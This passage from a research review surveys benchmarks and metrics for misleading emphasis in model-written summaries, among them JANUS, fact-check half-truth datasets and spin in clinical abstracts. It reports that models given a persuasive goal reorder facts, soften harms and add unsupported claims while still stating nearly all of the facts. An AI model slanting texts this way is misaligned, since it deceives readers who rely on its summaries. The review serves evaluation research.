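where $T^+$ and $T^-$ are the numbers of tokens spent on favourable and adverse facts. Counting words for simplicity, a text with 30 words on benefits and 10 on harms scores (30 − 10)/40 = 0.5, and one with equal space for both scores 0. JANUS then reports the change between versions. If the neutral text gave each side 20 words and the goal-driven text gave them 30 and 10, the shift would be 0.5.

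Space alone is a poor guide to emphasis in D. The measure assigns whole sentences to the facts they state, so D has 25 words on the benefit in men, 23 on the lack of effect in women and 21 on bleeding. Its emphasis score is (25 − 44)/69 = −0.28, which would mean that D leans towards the harms. The words "Most patients had no serious bleeding" count as space for the bleeding even though they reassure the reader. Ordering is a better guide because D states the benefit before both adverse facts and gets the maximum score of 1. A measure of framing should also detect the reassuring phrase.

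Giannouris and colleagues tested 12 configurations of eight models, four of which ran both with and without a reasoning mode. These are the shifts from the neutral version to the goal-driven one:

| Measure | Mean shift | Range across the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 0.006 | −0.004 to 0.031 |
| Specificity | 0.016 | −0.005 to 0.039 |
| Emphasis | 0.056 | −0.028 to 0.146 |
| Ordering | 0.106 | 0.035 to 0.171 |
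| Framing | 0.202 | 0.146 to 0.305 |

The shift in framing was significant for all 12 configurations, the shift in ordering for 11 and the shift in emphasis for seven. The average change in emphasis is tiny, equivalent to a text with 40 words about the facts spending 21 on the benefits and 19 on the harms instead of 20 on each. The change in ordering is equivalent to one pair in ten swapping places. Most models showed almost no distortion in legal scenarios, and distortion was greatest in scenarios about media, workplaces and finance.

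Coverage metrics would detect almost none of this. The neutral versions stated 99.5% of the facts and the goal-driven versions 98.7%. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop, from 99.2% of the adverse facts in its neutral versions to 95.8% in its goal-driven versions.

Selection may matter more in ordinary summarization than in JANUS. A JANUS source is a short scenario and six statements of about ten words each, so the model has little need to leave anything out. Someone condensing a 30-page report has to omit most of it and can favour one side by choosing what to keep.

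The texts also don't consist only of true statements. In the insurance example, the specialist's version adds that the network rule keeps premiums low, which isn't among the six facts provided. Only the neutral prompt includes an instruction to use nothing but those facts. When Giannouris and colleagues removed that instruction for two models, the ordering shift shrank from 0.092 to 0.071 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.085 to 0.055 for Llama 3.1 8B, while the other measures hardly changed. This difference between the prompts therefore doesn't explain the main result. But none of the five measures counts unsupported additions, so a misleading text in JANUS may also be false.

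JANUS also cannot detect a slant already present in a model's neutral summary. If that summary puts the harms last, the goal-driven summary could do the same and show no shift in ordering.

Two annotators compared the versions in 50 pairs, half with the highest overall distortion and half with the lowest. They chose the goal-driven version as giving a better impression than the facts warranted in 56% of judgments on the high-distortion pairs and 14% on the low-distortion pairs. This is good evidence for the measures taken together. However, the annotators could see all six facts, so they were judging whether a text would mislead someone else. Nobody measured what people believe after reading only the text.

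Giannouris and colleagues did not run any faithfulness metric on the texts. In a table of earlier evaluations, they list FActScore and QAGS as covering neither omission nor framing, but the table compares only the evaluations' designs.

Adding an instruction not to soften or amplify any fact reduced the framing shift from 0.185 to 0.065 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.234 to 0.087 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Changes of tone in ordinary summaries

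The models in JANUS have a motive to persuade. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, looked at summaries without one. Four models, all now old, summarized 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. GPT-4o mini then classified each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. If $f_c$ is the class of the source and $f_s$ the class of its summary, the score is the share of the $n$ summaries in which they differ:

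$$\varphi_{\text{frame}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\bigl(f_c^{(i)} \neq f_s^{(i)}\bigr)$$

On average, 21.86% of summaries changed class. Most moved into or out of neutral. Switches between positive and negative made up at most 0.8% of the news summaries and 4.0% of the review summaries. The most common change was from positive to neutral in the reviews and from negative to neutral in the news.

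Many of these changes are probably harmless. A summary can report an angry interview in calm words without misleading anyone, and a single adjective can move a borderline text from one class to another. Changes from neutral to negative, which affected 7.3% to 8.6% of the news summaries, are more worrying, though some may also be borderline. ExtEval's similar sentiment score was poor at identifying which summaries people found misleading.

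A second score measures whether a summary favors the beginning of its source. A program divides the source into thirds and measures how similar in meaning each third is to the summary. A summary has primacy bias if its similarity to the beginning exceeds its similarity to the middle by more than 0.05, which was true of 5.94% of summaries. The score reflects which part of the source a summary draws on, not how the summary arranges its own facts, so D could pass easily. News stories often begin with what matters most, and a good summary of such a story would also lean towards the beginning.

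Alessa and colleagues assumed, based on earlier psychological research, that a change of tone affects readers. Giannouris and colleagues cite a related paper by Alessa's team as evidence that model-written summaries can change human decisions. But neither score distinguishes a change of emphasis from an omission or a factual error, because the study did not hold the facts constant.

### Half-truths and misleading posts

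Fact-checkers have labelled misleading truths for years. The American organisation PolitiFact calls a statement "half true" if it is partly accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context. "Mostly false" covers statements that contain some truth but ignore critical facts that would give a different impression. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) describes a collection of 21,102 PolitiFact statements, of which 3,591 are half true and 3,422 mostly false.

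These labels don't distinguish between kinds of fault. A half-true statement may be partly wrong, omit something, or both. No label is reserved for a statement that includes all the relevant facts but arranges them misleadingly, and a politician's one-sentence claim has little room to do that.

*Beware of deception* (Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early half-truth detector based on natural language inference (NLI). Its premise is that evidence for a true claim entails it, evidence against a false claim contradicts it, and a hidden fact does neither. An NLI model picked one or two sentences from the fact-checker's explanation: the one that most clearly supported or contradicted the claim, and the one most clearly neutral towards it. A classifier given the claim and these sentences reached an F1 score of 0.82 at distinguishing true, half-true and false claims, compared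 with 0.72 when given the longer explanation.

This method would not transfer well to summaries, because it works only when a fact-checker has already chosen the facts that matter. The sentence about bleeding is neutral towards the claim "drug X cut strokes by 20% in men", but so is the number of participants. The fact-checker's explanation also sometimes reveals the verdict, as in one of the paper's examples, where the evidence includes the statement that "the ad exaggerates". *Recon, Answer, Verify* removes the section in which PolitiFact gives its ruling as a precaution.

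Later data sets include more context, but their labels still don't separate misleading emphasis from other problems. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) pairs 6,483 English posts and claims with news articles from the same week so that a program can reconstruct missing context, but its only labels are "real" and "misinformation". *AuditFraudBench* (2026) comes closer. Its annotators marked passages from company reports as misleading if they selectively emphasized favourable explanations, omitted material context, or played down one-off causes of growth. All of these receive the same label, and the passages are compared with outside evidence from enforcement cases.

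*What's Left Unsaid?* presents a benchmark of 6,000 news previews, each a headline with a picture, labeled by whether they give a misleading impression of the article. Each preview has two model-written interpretations, one based on the preview alone and the other on the whole article, and the preview counts as misleading if the two differ substantially. The benchmark includes only previews on which GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed, so it has fewer borderline cases than real news does. Three annotators checked the 1,000 test items and agreed with more than 94% of the labels.

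The best general-purpose model in the study, Qwen3-VL-235B, detected 76% of the misleading previews and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. A smaller reasoning model detected 79% but wrongly flagged 40%. These models had the full article, so the benchmark could be used to test judges. But it measures omission rather than misleading emphasis, because a preview leaves out nearly everything in the article, and the misleading ones in the study usually lacked background information.

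*RCMN* (Yi, 2026) extends the comparison of interpretations to 2,216 messages that professional fact-checkers had examined. One post gives accurate figures for changes in poverty under two American presidents. Readers will probably conclude that one president's policies reduced poverty and the other's increased it. The evidence does not warrant that conclusion, partly because of the pandemic and the temporary aid that came with it. The labels describe each message's likely interpretation and the warranted one. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted them and people verified them, so they are reasoned predictions of what readers would think.

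Of the messages with an identified cause, 17.6% mislead through omission or selective presentation, which the benchmark treats as a single category. Others involve fabrication, misattribution or exaggeration, which means many of the messages are simply false. Only 63 of the 2,216 messages are not misleading, too few to measure false alarms with much confidence.

Yi then gave five models the message and some context but not the evidence. The models described the likely interpretation correctly in 84% to 97% of cases, perhaps with help from the context. In one example, the context already describes a governor using a debt figure to criticize the president's economic policy. The models were much worse at recognizing omission or selective presentation, with F1 scores from 0.09 for Gemma 4 12B to 0.46 for Claude Fable 5, as expected when they could not look up what the message had left out. Faithfulness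 metrics have access to the source, so these scores do not predict how well they would perform, and Yi did not test any.

### Spin in medical abstracts

Medicine has a collection with ratings from actual readers. Researchers call the distorted presentation of a study's results "spin". According to *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026), manual audits found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field. One form changes the order of the main and secondary outcomes, so that a disappointing main result attracts less attention.

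In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 language models on 30 pairs of abstracts from an earlier experiment with clinicians and cancer researchers. Each pair has an abstract with spin, from a cancer trial that found no significant benefit on its main outcomes, and a rewrite without the spin that is within 25 words of the same length. The experts had rated from 0 to 10 whether the treatment would benefit patients, and spin raised their ratings by 0.71 points. It raised the models' ratings by 3.38 points on average, although those models are now old.

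The models often recognized spin when asked about it directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly, and the average for all 22 models was 67%. When they were prompted to check for spin before rating the benefit, the average rise in their ratings fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. A similar step might help a judge of summaries.

Spin also remained when the models rewrote the abstracts for readers at a fifth-grade level. Three other models rated the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points higher if the simplified text came from a spun abstract. A metric that compared the simplified text with the abstract could give it a perfect score, because the spin is already in the abstract.

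The pairs are seriously flawed as a test of emphasis because the two versions give different facts. In the published example, the original reports how long responses lasted (a median of 19.0 months on the treatment and 10.8 on the comparator). The rewrite drops these figures and adds death rates. The original also concludes that the treatment was "at least as effective", which goes beyond what its non-significant result supports. The experts' ratings therefore reflect emphasis, omission and overstatement together. Nobody has reported how SummaC or any similar metric scores the pairs.

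*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) compares a metric with human ratings of one-sidedness. Three models wrote 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials, and an NLI model scored every sentence against the trial record. One annotator rated 51 of the summaries on six scales from 1 to 3, where 3 is best. The selective-reporting scale measures whether a summary balances positive and negative findings without emphasizing the favourable ones.

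These ratings correlated with the average probability of contradiction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.66. Williams concludes that contradiction scores are sensitive to one-sided reporting. But 3 is the best rating, so unless the analysis reversed one of the scales, a positive correlation means that more balanced summaries received higher contradiction scores, the opposite of what the metric should do. A plausible reason is that balanced summaries contain more statements such as "the drug had no effect in women". Mujahid and colleagues found that rephrasing with negations lowered the scores of all six metrics they tested. With 51 summaries and one annotator, the result is weak evidence either way.

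### What remains unmeasured

None of these collections meets all four conditions:

| Source | True statements only? | Same facts in both versions? | Impression on readers? | Faithfulness metrics scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues (MontageLie) | Events true, order false | Yes, apart from order | No | Yes |
| Giannouris and colleagues (JANUS) | Mostly | Nearly | Predicted by two people who saw all the facts | No |
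| Alessa and colleagues | Not checked | No | No | No |
| *What's Left Unsaid?* | Yes | No | Predicted by models, checked by people | No |
| Yi (RCMN) | No | No | Predicted by a model, checked by people | No |
| Yun and colleagues | Mostly | No | Rated by experts | No |
| Williams | No | No | Balance rated by one annotator | Yes |

JANUS comes closest to measuring misleading emphasis. It shows that models reorder and reword facts when they have a goal, and that counting the facts would not reveal this. MontageLie shows that several popular metrics barely detect a false order of events. No one has yet measured how much a human reader's beliefs change when only the emphasis changes, or whether any faithfulness metric responds to that change in emphasis.

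Recent work on testing metrics has not addressed misleading emphasis. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) alters answers at several levels of severity and checks whether a metric ranks them in the right order, but the alterations are factual errors.

The same design would work for emphasis. Researchers could take the six facts of a JANUS scenario and write several versions that state all of them, ranging from an even-handed account to one that leads with the benefits and plays down the harms. A different group of people would read each version and estimate how likely the harms are. If the estimates fell from one version to the next, a metric that measures emphasis should rank the versions in the same order. The study would need human readers for only a few hundred short texts, and anyone could then run existing metrics and judges on the same texts.
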